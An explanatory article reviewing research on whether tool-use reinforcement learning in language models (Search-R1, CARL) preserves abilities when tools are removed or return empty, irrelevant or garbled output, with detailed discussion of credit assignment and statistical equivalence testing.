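# Do gains from tool-use reinforcement learning survive when the tools are removed or return nothing useful?

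## Tool-use training, and the three questions a tool-removal test can ask

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. What it can do without tools comes from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A tool is an outside program that the model can call by writing a request in an agreed format, such as a search engine, a code interpreter, or a function that enlarges part of an image. Tools are useful because a model's weights contain nothing about events after its training data ends, and because models make mistakes in long calculations.

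Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, identify three ways to get a model to use tools. Developers can describe the tool in the prompt and rely on the model's existing abilities. They can use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example transcripts, or reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. Tool-use reinforcement learning has produced large gains on benchmarks, but mostly on benchmarks where the tool is available. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* that such scores cannot show whether the model itself improved or only its handling of the tool. Telling the two apart requires testing the model without the tool. Most of the controlled experiments that do this use models of 0.5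 to 8 billion weights, much smaller than the leading commercial systems, so their results may not apply to those systems.

### How a model uses a search engine

The standard example is the Search-R1 method (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). In one test question, the model must name the city and state where the singer behind a perfume named Curious was born. The model first writes a line of reasoning, then a search query between two special markers. When the closing marker appears, the software around the model pauses generation, sends the query to a search engine and pastes the returned passages into the transcript. The model then continues writing with those passages in its context.

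In this case, the first search brings up Britney Spears, and a second, on her birthplace, brings up McComb, Mississippi. The model runs an unnecessary third search, on McComb, and then writes its answer between another pair of markers. The loop ends when the model answers or uses up its budget of actions, which Jin and colleagues set at four. If the model writes neither a search nor an answer, the software inserts a stock sentence saying the action was wrong, and the loop continues.

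The prompt explains all this in advance. It tells the model to reason whenever it receives new information, and allows it to search any number of times if it lacks some knowledge and to answer directly otherwise. Text that tells a model what tools exist and how to call them is called a tool schema.

The model only writes a search request. Another program determines what appears next in the transcript, so an experimenter who controls that program can put anything there, or nothing.

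### Training on the final answer alone

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models, an open-weight family from Alibaba, mainly at 3 and 7 billion parameters. The training questions came from two public collections, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Many HotpotQA questions require the model to combine two facts. The search engine returned three passages per query from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Training ran for 500 steps.

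The reward is as simple as it could be. If the final answer equals the reference answer after minor tidying of the text, the attempt earns 1, and otherwise it earns 0. This test is exact match (EM), and a single reward of this kind, given at the end for the final answer, is an outcome reward. A well-chosen query earns nothing by itself. Training then looks for the weights that maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · D_KL( π_θ(y | x; R) ‖ π_ref(y | x; R) )

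where x is a question, y the whole response, R the search engine, r the reward, π_θ the model in training and π_ref the model it started from. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for drift: D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and is zero when the two agree. The number β sets the price of moving. Jin and colleagues set it to 0.001, which is cheap. Suppose the trained model makes its responses e^100 times as probable as the starting model would, taking the average on a log scale. On the formula as written, the penalty is 0.1, a tenth of what one correct answer earns.

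This penalty only partly protects what the model could do before, since it discourages change without preventing it. Jin and colleagues also compute it on responses that contain search results, so it compares the two models only where search was available. It does not directly protect behaviour under a prompt that mentions no tool, though it may do so indirectly, since the same weights produce behaviour with and without the tool. Some training recipes drop the penalty altogether. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) does so by default when training models to operate a computer terminal.

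Most training in this field uses one of two algorithms, and Search-R1 has a version trained with each. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the formulas for both. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second component, the critic, to predict the eventual reward. It makes the model's choices more probable when they turn out better than the critic predicted and less probable when they turn out worse. It also clips each update, which removes the incentive to move far from the previous version of the model at once. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several responses to the same question and scores each by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token the model wrote in a response gets that response's score.

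This shared score can reward needless searches along with useful ones. Jin and colleagues sample five responses per question for GRPO. If two are right and three wrong, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each right response scores about +1.2 and each wrong one about −0.8. A needless third search, like the one in the perfume transcript, would get the same +1.2 as the two searches that found the answer. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) criticize this in *Knowing When to Ask*, and their method, CARL, assigns credit to each call separately. If all five responses are right, all five score zero, so on questions the model already gets right every time, GRPO neither discourages needless searching nor reinforces answering from memory.

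### Why training skips the tool's own words

A finished transcript mixes text from the model with text from the tool. Search-R1 masks the tool's text by leaving those tokens out of the gradient, the calculation that determines how each weight should change. Without the mask, a correct answer about Britney Spears would also make the model more likely to produce the retrieved Wikipedia sentences about her perfume. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which describes a system for querying databases, likewise argues that training on the returned rows would reward memorising the database and corrupt the gradient with tokens the model did not generate. The masked text stays in the model's context, so the model's later words still depend on it.

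Masking is standard but open to dispute. Shrivastava and colleagues keep it for the reward and add a separate term that trains the model to predict the terminal's output. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) question its use in the imitation stage that often comes before reinforcement learning.

With the mask, Search-R1 training directly raises the probability of writing "McComb, Mississippi" after a passage that contains those words, but not when there is no passage in view. Some of the learning may still carry over to answering without the tool, and better reasoning habits probably would. The objective does not reward this carryover, so experiments are needed to show whether it happens.

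### Three questions

An experimenter who removes the tool may want to know any of three things, and discussions often run them together.

Capability preservation means that the trained model does as well without tools as the model it was trained from. Gain transfer means that the improvement made during tool-use training also appears when the model works alone. Graceful degradation means that when a tool is still available but fails or returns useless output, the model loses little accuracy on questions it can answer without the tool, and says when it cannot answer.

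The first two questions require a tool-free evaluation, with no tool offered or executed. Testing gain transfer also requires a tool-available evaluation of the same checkpoint (the saved weights at one point in training), because otherwise there is no gain to compare against. Testing graceful degradation requires questions the model can answer from its weights alone (its memory-answerable questions). Kumar and colleagues count a question as memory-answerable if the starting model gets it right in at least one of five tool-free attempts. This rule is lenient, because pure guessing on a yes-or-no question would pass it about 97 percent of the time.

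The scores below are invented. Models A, B and C come from the same starting model and reach the same score when search works.

| Invented scores, in percent | Starting model | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, search working | 35 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| The same questions, no tool | 30 | 30 | 45 | 24 |
| Arithmetic, no tool | 70 | 70 | 52 | 55 |
| Own memory-answerable questions, search working | – | 85 | 85 | 85 |
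| Own memory-answerable questions, search returns junk | – | 50 | 52 | 82 |
| Other questions, search returns junk: admits it has no answer | – | 10 | 10 | 80 |

Model A passes only on preservation. It kept its original abilities, but its 20-point gain disappears without the search engine, and junk in the search results badly degrades its performance. Model B passes on gain transfer, since 15 of its 20 points remain without the tool, but its arithmetic score fell by 18 points and it handles junk as poorly as A does. Model C handles junk well and indicates when it has no answer, but without the tool it performs worse than the starting model on both tasks.

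Model B can fail on preservation only because the table includes a second task. On a single test, a tool-free gain rules out an average loss, although the model may now miss some questions it used to get right. A claim that a model "kept its abilities" therefore covers only the abilities that were tested. The table counts a question as memory-answerable if the trained model can recall the answer. If it had used the starting model's recall instead, Model C's forgetting would have appeared in the junk row and looked like trouble with junk.

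Exact-match scoring can also reward a change in answer format. A model that learns during training to write "McComb, Mississippi" instead of a full sentence will score higher without the tool too, even if it has learned no new facts and reasons no better. This technically meets the definition of gain transfer, but it is not what most people usually mean by the term.

### Losing a resource and losing an ability

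Model A's score drops from 55 to 30 when the search engine is removed. The starting model also scored 30, so this drop is not tool dependence. Without a source to consult, a model will miss questions whose answers are not in its weights, however well it was trained.

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) draws this distinction for people who work with AI. When someone does worse after losing a useful aid, the drop alone is not evidence that using the aid damaged their competence, because they may just be missing its help. The paper proposes comparing how the person does with how they would have done if the interaction had gone differently. This comparison is hard to arrange for people but fairly easy for models, because the starting checkpoint is saved and anyone can test it again.

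Model C's score falls 31 points, from 55 to 24, when the search engine is removed. The starting model scores 30 without search, so the first 25 points of the drop bring Model C down to the starting model's level, and only the remaining 6 are a loss of ability.

Model A can also be compared with a model trained on the same questions by the same method, but without a search engine. Jin and colleagues trained such a model as a baseline for Search-R1. If that model scored 40 on the factual questions in the table, Model A, at 30, would be 10 points below it despite having lost nothing it started with. If tool dependence means doing worse without the tool than the model would have done had it not been trained with it, then whether Model A is dependent depends on whether the alternative was no further training or training without search. The starting model is the better comparison for measuring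 damage. Comparing Model A with the model trained without search is also fair, but it measures how much lower the score is from training with search instead of without it, not whether any ability eroded.

### Ways of taking a tool away

"Without the tool" can mean at least six different things, and they do not test the same behaviour.

The simplest way to remove a tool is not to mention it. Ma and colleagues define their tool-free test as one where the model gets no external tools and answers from the original input. This suits tests of preservation and gain transfer. But a model that has just been trained to use tools may still write a search request, and if nothing comes back, the attempt can end without an answer. A score of zero may then be weak evidence of what the model knows.

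The prompt can also describe the tool while the software blocks it. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines its no-tool setting as one that disallows code actions, so the model must reason entirely in words. The definition doesn't specify whether the prompt still describes the code interpreter. It should specify this, because merely showing a model a tool can lower its accuracy.

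In the other four conditions, the call goes through but the result is faulty. The tool may return nothing, or it may return junk, such as a passage about an unrelated subject or a string of garbled characters. Kumar and colleagues test all three and force the model to call the tool. Without forced calls, a model that rarely searches would rarely see the junk and would look more robust than it is. Experimenters can also spoil the tool during training instead of afterwards. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) does this with a search engine that returns random noise. That is a different experiment, because the model can learn during training that the tool is useless.

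The tool may instead return an error message, which is a signalled failure. How familiar this is to the model depends on its training. Code interpreters routinely return error messages, so a model trained with one has probably seen many. Search-R1's procedure has no step for a failed search. Its search engine returns the three top-ranked passages, whether or not they help, so a model trained this way has seen useless passages but perhaps never an error or an empty page.

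In the last condition, the tool returns a plausible falsehood, such as a well-written passage stating that Britney Spears was born in Houston. Nothing in the output signals a failure, so the model can detect the error only through a conflict with its own memory or with another search result. If the answer isn't in its memory and it is allowed only one search, it cannot detect the error.

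## A search-and-code model tested with its tools taken away

CARL (Competence-Aware Reinforcement Learning) is one of the few tool-training methods published with a direct test of whether models keep their existing capabilities. Kumar and colleagues, at Microsoft AI, trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to search and to run code. On four standard benchmarks taken without any tools, the trained models scored almost the same as the models they started from. The strength of this evidence depends on what the training rewarded and what the four benchmarks can detect.

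A CARL model does all its calculating and searching in blocks of Python code, where it writes arithmetic or calls a ready-made search function that returns three passages from Wikipedia. The roughly 170,000 training questions came from HotpotQA and 2WikiMQA, which both require combining facts from Wikipedia, and from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. For testing, Kumar and colleagues held back MuSiQue, whose questions chain together two to four facts, and FinQA, which requires calculations from financial tables. The only reward is an outcome reward of 1 or 0, as in Search-R1.

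### Separate credit for each step

CARL divides an attempt into segments. In an *invoke* segment, the model reasons and writes a block of code, and the software runs it and shows the model the output. In an *assimilate* segment, the model writes a short extract of what matters in that output, and the software then deletes the raw output and keeps the extract. In the *commit* segment, the model gives its final answer. An attempt with one tool call has three segments, and an attempt with no calls has only the commit segment.

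CARL uses PPO, and at each boundary between segments its critic estimates V, the probability that the attempt will end in a correct answer. The critic is a small network attached to the model. Before the main training, Kumar and colleagues trained it on 32,000 attempts by the starting model. The model had to use a tool in half of these attempts and was not allowed to use one in the other half, which let the critic learn which questions the model could answer from memory.

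The credit for a segment is the change in the critic's estimate across it:

credit = V(next boundary) − V(current boundary)

For the last segment, the actual reward R (1 or 0) replaces the next estimate, so the credit is R − V(current boundary).

Kumar and colleagues describe a failed attempt to answer when a film's director was born. The search found a passage with the director's name and year of birth, but the model's extract kept the name and dropped the year. The search received +0.28 and the extraction −0.22. The table below reproduces both figures, assuming the critic's first estimate was 0.40.

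| Segment | V before | V after | CARL's credit | R − V before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search (invoke) | 0.40 | 0.68 | +0.28 | −0.40 |
| Extraction (assimilate) | 0.68 | 0.46 | −0.22 | −0.68 |
| Wrong answer (commit) | 0.46 | 0 (the reward) | −0.46 | −0.46 |

CARL's three credits add up to −0.40, the final reward minus the first estimate. CARL changes how this total is divided among the segments. In the last column, each segment's credit also includes the credits of all later segments. Every credit in a failed attempt is then negative, so training discourages the good search too. If the model had guessed the right year despite the bad extraction, the answer would have received +0.54 under CARL, and the extraction would still have received −0.22.

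A setting called λ moves the method between these two columns, from CARL's credit at λ = 0 to the last column's at λ = 1. At 3 billion parameters, the average score over five benchmarks was 48.0 with λ at 0 and 40.9 with λ at 1. Kumar and colleagues ran each setting with three different random seeds, so the gap is good evidence that separate credit helps.

However, the critic is often wrong. An annotator examined 86 cases in which a search had found the answer but the extraction had lost it. The critic's estimate fell in 62 of them (72 percent), but it did not reflect the bad extraction in the other 24.

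### Results with the tools working

Kumar and colleagues compared CARL with a version of Search-R1 that they retrained on their own data using PPO. They prepared its critic the same way as CARL's, and this version scored higher than the published one. The scores below are for the 7-billion-parameter models on 500 questions per benchmark, averaged over three training runs. The scoring is slightly looser than strict exact match, because when the reference answer has several words, a longer response that contains it also counts as correct.

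| Benchmark | Search-R1 (PPO) | CARL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.8 | 47.9 | +5.1 |
| 2WikiMQA | 41.7 | 48.3 | +6.6 |
| MuSiQue | 22.1 | 30.4 | +8.3 |

Kumar and colleagues found almost the same average gap when they repeated the comparison on the full question sets. Separate credit may not explain the whole gap, since CARL also replaces raw search results with short extracts and Search-R1 does not.

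CARL also searches less when it doesn't need to. On about 370 questions answerable from memory, the CARL model called a tool 38.6 percent of the time, compared with 82.6 percent for the Search-R1 model, and was more accurate (87.0 versus 77.2). When the critic's estimate of success is already high, a search can hardly raise it, so the search receives almost no credit.

### The same models without tools

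For the preservation test, Kumar and colleagues removed the tools and ran the starting and trained models on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark, no tools | 7B before | 7B after | 3B before | 3B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (percent) | 74.2 | 74.3 | 65.8 | 65.5 |
| GSM8K (percent) | 91.6 | 91.4 | 85.3 | 85.6 |
| TruthfulQA (percent) | 58.7 | 58.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |
| WikiText-103 (perplexity, lower is better) | 6.82 | 6.84 | 8.41 | 8.39 |

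MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from the humanities to the sciences. TruthfulQA asks questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. The version used here lists several true and false answers and scores the model by the probability it gives to the true ones. WikiText-103 is a collection of Wikipedia articles, and perplexity on it measures how well a model predicts each next token. A perplexity of 6.82 means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

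GSM8K is the only one of the four that requires the model to write out its reasoning, so it matters most for judging whether tool training weakens a model's own thinking. It is also the easiest for CARL to pass, because GSM8K questions were in the training data. The 7B model had also largely stopped using the calculator on them, skipping it on 96 percent of questions when tools were available. It scored 91.5 with tools and 91.4 without, but removing a tool the model hardly uses is a weak test of whether it depends on that tool.

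FinQA would have been a harder test because it was not in the training data and the 3B model averaged 2.41 tool calls per question on it. Kumar and colleagues could have left the financial tables in the prompt, switched Python off and compared the model with its starting point, but they report no such comparison.

### Finding no change and showing equivalence

Kumar and colleagues say the differences in their table are within evaluation noise. They give no error bars for the table and no question counts, and do not say whether the scores come from one training run or several. Even with error bars, "within noise" would mean only that the test found no clear difference, and a small test can easily miss a real one.

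A test on GSM8K's 1,319 questions could easily miss a small loss in accuracy. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that when two models answer the same questions, only the questions that exactly one of them gets right help to tell them apart. If the models are equally accurate, the variance of the difference between their scores is the share of such questions divided by the total number of questions. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) measured this disagreement between models and compressed copies of themselves, which store each weight with less precision, and found a median of 7.7 percent on GSM8K. If a CARL model disagreed with its starting model at that rate and had really lost one percentage point of accuracy, the test by Kübler and colleagues would detect the loss only about 37 percent of the time.

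To show equivalence, an experimenter first has to set a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. The experimenter then usually runs two one-sided tests (TOST), one to reject the hypothesis that the trained model is worse by at least the margin, and one to reject the hypothesis that it is better by at least the margin. Rejecting both at the 5 percent level is the same as finding that the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

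Singh gives the number of questions this needs:

n = ( (1.645 + 0.842) · √p / m )²

Here p is the share of questions on which the models disagree and m is the margin, both as fractions. The 1.645 comes from the 5 percent error rate, and the 0.842 from requiring the test to succeed 80 percent of the time when the models are equally accurate. At the median disagreement rates, a margin of two points requires 1,184 questions on GSM8K and 2,164 on MMLU. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions required. GSM8K is just large enough for a margin of two points and far too small for a margin of one. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced MMLU, reports 14,079 test questions, enough for either margin.

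A difference can also be statistically significant but small enough for the results to count as equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, found statistically significant differences between the two languages for four models. All were under five points, well within the benchmark's ten-point equivalence margin.

Kumar and colleagues set no margin, which is common. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, and none came with a numerical margin set in advance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) calculates the smallest margin that the data would support. The figures below come from applying that method to CARL's published scores.

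| Benchmark and model | Reported change (points) | Smallest margin at typical disagreement | Smallest margin at the largest possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 7B | +0.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| MMLU, 3B | −0.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| GSM8K, 7B | −0.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| GSM8K, 3B | +0.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

The third column uses Singh's median disagreement rates, which may be too low for a model trained with reinforcement learning. The last column instead uses the highest disagreement rate possible given the model's scores. On GSM8K, for example, the 7B model missed 8.4 percent of questions before training and 8.6 percent after, so the two versions can disagree on at most 17.0 percent.

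Both columns assume that Kumar and colleagues used the full test sets. Their main results use samples of 500 questions, but they likely used the full set for GSM8K. The 3B starting model scored 85.3, which a single run over 500 questions couldn't produce because its score would be a multiple of 0.2.

The evidence that performance was preserved is therefore stronger than its presentation suggests. Training probably lowered these models' scores by no more than about a point on MMLU and two or three points on GSM8K. Singh's formula does not cover TruthfulQA, which gives each question a graded score instead of marking it right or wrong. But TensorFlow's *truthful qa* page lists 817 questions, so a margin of two points would hold unless the changes on individual questions had a standard deviation above about 31 points. That seems unlikely for models whose scores changed so little on the other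 benchmarks. These margins apply only to the models that Kumar and colleagues tested, and another training run might change scores more.

A model's average score can also stay steady while many of its individual answers change. Singh found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, and in 128 of them the two models got different questions right. If CARL changed MMLU answers at Singh's median rate of 14 percent, almost 2,000 questions would have switched between right and wrong while the total number of correct answers changed by about 14. The trained model might have lost some facts and gained others. Checking this would require the model's answers to individual questions before and after training.

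The score also depends on the rule a program uses to find the final answer in the model's response. When Singh changed only that rule, the score on one set of GSM8K responses rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent. If training improved the format of CARL's answers even slightly, that could hide a small loss in arithmetic.

### What the other three benchmarks leave unmeasured

MMLU gives the model the correct answer along with three wrong ones. Recognising an answer is easier than recalling it, and a search agent without its search engine has to recall. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2025) found signs that models may regard several options as correct and pick the least bad one. A model could therefore become less sure of a fact and still choose the right letter. Balepur (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, discusses guessing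 and bias in such tests, but thinks better question-writing and scoring can fix many of the problems.

TruthfulQA has a more specific flaw, which is that the wording of its multiple-choice options often gives away the answer. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6 percent on one multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with a new multiple-choice version. A steady score on the old one may mean only that the model still reacts to the same clues in the wording.

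Perplexity covers much more text but is a weak measure of reasoning. The model predicts each token of an article after reading the real text up to that point, so it never has to build on its own earlier words. Perplexity therefore doesn't penalize a model for carrying a mistake from the second line of a calculation through to the end. It also averages over every token, and most tokens in an article are not facts that anyone would look up.

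These three tests would probably not detect a trained model that still writes search requests when it has no tools. The model writes nothing in a perplexity test, which measures how well it predicts existing text. It also writes nothing in multiple-choice tests scored in the usual way, by comparing the probabilities it gives to the options. GSM8K lets the model write freely, but CARL had already learned to skip the tool on those questions.

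### Why the scores held steady

Kumar and colleagues conclude from this test and a second one with broken tools that teaching tool use through segment-level credit does not create tool dependence. The scores suggest that this training did little harm to the abilities they measured. But the scores do not show that segment-level credit was the reason, because there is no matching table for Search-R1, which might have kept its scores just as well.

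There are good reasons to think it might. Kumar and colleagues trained both methods with a learning rate of one millionth, which keeps each weight update very small, and with the same weak drift penalty as the original Search-R1. The learning rate may have had more effect than the penalty, although small changes can add up over 40,000 updates. The GSM8K questions in the training data are a third possible reason, at least for the GSM8K score.

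Kumar and colleagues trained CARL models at λ = 1, which removes the separate credit and changes nothing else. Testing those models on the same four benchmarks would show whether separate credit protects a model's abilities or only improves its use of tools.

### The missing scores on search questions

The four benchmarks test only preservation. Testing gain transfer would require removing the tools on benchmarks where training produced large gains. GSM8K was not one of these, since the 7B starting model already scored 91.8 before training when given tools and a suitable prompt, slightly more than the trained model.

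The gains were on the other benchmarks and raised the average over all five. Without tools, the 7B starting model averaged 36 percent. It averaged 43.4 percent when a prompt told it to use tools on every question, and 55.5 percent with tools after CARL training. So the tools alone added about 7 points, and training added another 12. The paper doesn't report the trained model's scores without tools on HotpotQA, 2WikiMQA, MuSiQue or FinQA, so we can't tell how much of the 12-point gain, if any, would remain without them.

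The 7B CARL model answered 61.4 percent of the memory-answerable questions without calling a tool, and it got 13.0 percent of the whole set wrong. Even if all its errors were on questions it answered without a tool, it would have been right on about 79 percent of those. It could clearly still recall a good deal of factual knowledge without a search. But it chose which questions to answer alone, and the starting model could already answer all of them at least some of the time, so these results are limited evidence of whether training added anything. The same limit applies to the forced-call test with useless output.

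Getting the missing scores would take little compute. To sort the questions, Kumar and colleagues had the starting models answer them under a prompt that forbids tools and code. Collecting 80,000 such answers from the 7B model took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. Giving the trained model the same prompt on the 1,500 search questions in the main test would take a small fraction of that time.

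## The same model forced to use a tool that returns nothing useful

In the second CARL test, Kumar and colleagues made the trained model call a tool on each of 200 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMQA that were answerable from memory. In the control condition, the search engine worked. In the other three conditions, the model received an empty string, a passage belonging to a different question, or garbled text.

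| Tool output | 7B EM | 7B right answers | 7B net loss | 3B EM | 3B right answers | 3B net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working search | 85.5 | 171 | – | 77.5 | 155 | – |
| Empty string | 83.0 | 166 | 5 | 74.0 | 148 | 7 |
| Irrelevant passage | 79.5 | 159 | 12 | 71.5 | 143 | 12 |
| Garbled text | 78.0 | 156 | 15 | 69.5 | 139 | 16 |

When search returned garbled text, the 7B model still gave 91 percent as many right answers as it did with working search. This appears to be good evidence for the accuracy half of graceful degradation, though it rests on small numbers of lost answers from only one of the three trained models at each size.

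### Answers lost and answers gained

The loss of 15 is a net figure, so the 7B model may have lost 15 right answers and gained none, or lost 40 and gained 25 that it had missed with working search. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends comparing scores question by question for this reason, but Kumar and colleagues do not report the gains and losses separately.

The test by Kübler and colleagues, an exact version of McNemar's test for paired results, needs only these two counts. If bad output really made no difference, each changed answer would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, like the toss of a coin. With b answers lost and c gained, the p-value is the chance of at least b heads in b + c tosses:

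p = [ C(b+c, b) + C(b+c, b+1) + … + C(b+c, b+c) ] / 2^(b+c)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For 15 lost and none gained, only one sequence of tosses is as extreme, so p = 1/2^15, or about 0.00003. For 40 lost and 25 gained, p is about 0.04.

| Lost | Gained | One-sided p | Rough 95 percent interval for the loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0.00003 | 3.8 to 11.2 |
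| 23 | 8 | 0.005 | 2.1 to 12.9 |
| 40 | 25 | 0.04 | −0.3 to 15.3 |

A p-value of 0.04 is weak evidence here. It doubles to 0.08 in a two-sided test, which also allows for bad output helping, and testing three kinds of bad output per model gives three chances of a fluke. The intervals use a standard error of √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n, where n is 200, and assume a normal distribution. *Position* (2025) argues against that assumption for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions, so the intervals are only a guide, but the p-values don't depend on the assumption.

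The 40–25 split is possible but unlikely. With working search the 7B model missed only 29 questions, so it would have had to get 25 of them right after receiving garbled text. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) points out that on four-option tests, changing a right answer always makes it wrong, but a changed wrong answer has only a one in three chance of becoming right. Open questions have many more possible wrong answers, which would lower that chance, but the starting model could sometimes answer these questions. The loss from garbled text is therefore probably real.

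The loss from an empty string at 7B is much less certain. If the model lost five answers and gained none, p is 1/32, or 0.03, but if it lost six and gained one, p is 0.06. Small numerical differences between runs can alone produce that many changes. Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged 8-billion-parameter model on the same questions, with random sampling of words turned off, and 1.3 percent of its scores flipped. Changing only the hardware or the serving software flipped up to 2.8 percent. On 200 questions, those rates would change about three to six answers.

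The test also cannot rank garbled text against an irrelevant passage. The two conditions differ by three questions at 7B and four at 3B, so even if every changed answer went the same way, the p-values would be 0.13 and 0.06.

### What the control condition hides

Kumar and colleagues measure every loss relative to the score with working search. This combines the effect of losing passages that might have helped with the effect of any distracting text that a broken tool may return instead. A tool-free score on the same 200 questions would separate the two, but the paper does not report one. If the 7B model would have scored 83 without tools, the empty string did not lower its score, and garbled text lowered it by 5 points through distraction. If it would have scored 90, even working search lowered its score by 4.5 points, and garbled text lowered it by 12.

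In the second case, the tool works but can still do harm. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, made the comparison that CARL's test lacks. They scored models on the same questions with no tool, with a required call and with a free choice. One task asked for descriptions of people, places and other entities that users had mentioned in real chats. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B did well without search on 150 of the 500 questions, but its factual accuracy fell on 48 of those 150 when it had to search. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, averaged 0.85 without search and 0.86 when it had to search. Picking the better of its two answers to each question would have given 0.94. Some of that gap is luck, because picking the better of two attempts would raise the average even if search made no difference, but the gap suggests that required searches helped on some questions and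 hurt on others.

The empty-string condition is the closest CARL's test comes to a tool-free score. The model has still seen the tool described, written a call and had to summarise an empty result, but it has no distracting text to read. Compared with this condition, the 7B model got 7 fewer answers right when the tool returned an irrelevant passage and 10 fewer when it returned garbled text. The 3B model got 5 and 9 fewer. So the models appear to ignore most irrelevant or garbled text, though not all of it.

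### Did training teach the model to discard junk?

A CARL model writes an extract to replace each tool output. Kumar and colleagues say that the credit for this extraction is negative whenever retrieval does not help, which teaches the model to discard bad output instead of copying it. By their explanation, when the tool later breaks, the model leaves the bad output out of its extract and answers from memory.

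The stated sign does not follow from CARL's formula, in which each segment's credit is the change in the critic's estimate V. If the critic detects junk, V drops as soon as the junk arrives, so the search receives negative credit. In one of the paper's examples, a search about a person's birthplace returned a passage on someone else with a similar name, and the search received −0.31. The extraction then starts from the lowered estimate, and discarding the junk may raise V again, which would give the extraction positive credit.

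The values below are invented, for a question the model knows.

| Critic and extract | V before search | V with junk in view | V after extraction | Credit for search | Credit for extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic notices junk; extract omits it | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.78 | −0.20 | +0.18 |
| Critic notices junk; extract copies it | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Critic misses junk; extract omits it | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0 | −0.02 |
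| Critic misses junk; extract copies it | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0 | −0.25 |

Omitting the junk can earn positive or negative credit, depending on whether the critic's earlier value estimate, V, already reflected the junk. In both cases, omitting it earns 0.23 more than copying it, because V with the junk in view is the same whatever the model writes next. Subtracting a fixed amount from the credit of every possible extract leaves the average training update unchanged (before PPO's clipping), so a penalty that fell equally on all extracts after a failed search would have no average effect on training. The explanation therefore requires the critic to rate a transcript without junk above one with junk copied into it.

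That is plausible, but the paper's check of the critic left out the relevant cases, the 39 in which the search itself had failed. Kumar and colleagues marked these out of scope and reported neither which way the critic's estimate should move nor which way it did. The annotator looked at the 86 lost answers described earlier and at 175 cases in which the extract kept the answer. The critic's estimate rose in 139 of those 175.

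Some indirect evidence supports the explanation. The 7B model became more selective over training, as its average extract shrank from 198 tokens to 84 and the share of tokens relevant to the answer rose from 0.48 to 0.79. It also had practice with useless passages, since its search engine often returned them. Annotators examined 100 wrong answers on MuSiQue and traced 48 of them to irrelevant search results.

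Deleting the original output could produce much of the same robustness even if the model learned no such lesson. By the time a CARL model writes its answer, the garbled text is gone, except for whatever the model copied. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) identifies "intrusion heads", components of a model whose attention to irrelevant text coincides with weaker support for the right answer. Deletion may help because these heads cannot attend to text that is no longer in the context.

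No experiment in the CARL paper removes the rewrite. One ablation gave the search and the extraction a single shared credit, which lowered the 3B model's average over five benchmarks from 48.0 to 46.0, but the software still deleted the raw output. Kumar and colleagues say that this does not isolate the effect of the compression. If the shared-credit models ignored junk in the broken-tool test as well as the standard CARL models do, separate credit for extraction would not explain that ability. Running the standard models with the raw output left in place would show how much the deletion contributes.

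The paper adds that the critic had already rated the model as likely to answer these questions correctly. The critic is used only during training, so its estimate cannot cause the finished model to fall back on memory. The critic and the model share most of their weights, so the model may have a similar signal of its own, but the forced-call test doesn't measure it.

### How well the model knew the 200 questions

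Kumar and colleagues chose questions that the starting model could answer, which is reasonable for testing whether junk search results disrupt existing knowledge. But a question qualified if the model answered it correctly at least once in five attempts, which lets in many questions that the model usually gets wrong. A question it gets right 20 percent of the time has a 67 percent chance of qualifying, and one it gets right 10 percent of the time has a 41 percent chance. A working search tool helps on such questions, so losing it lowers the score even if the junk doesn't distract the model.

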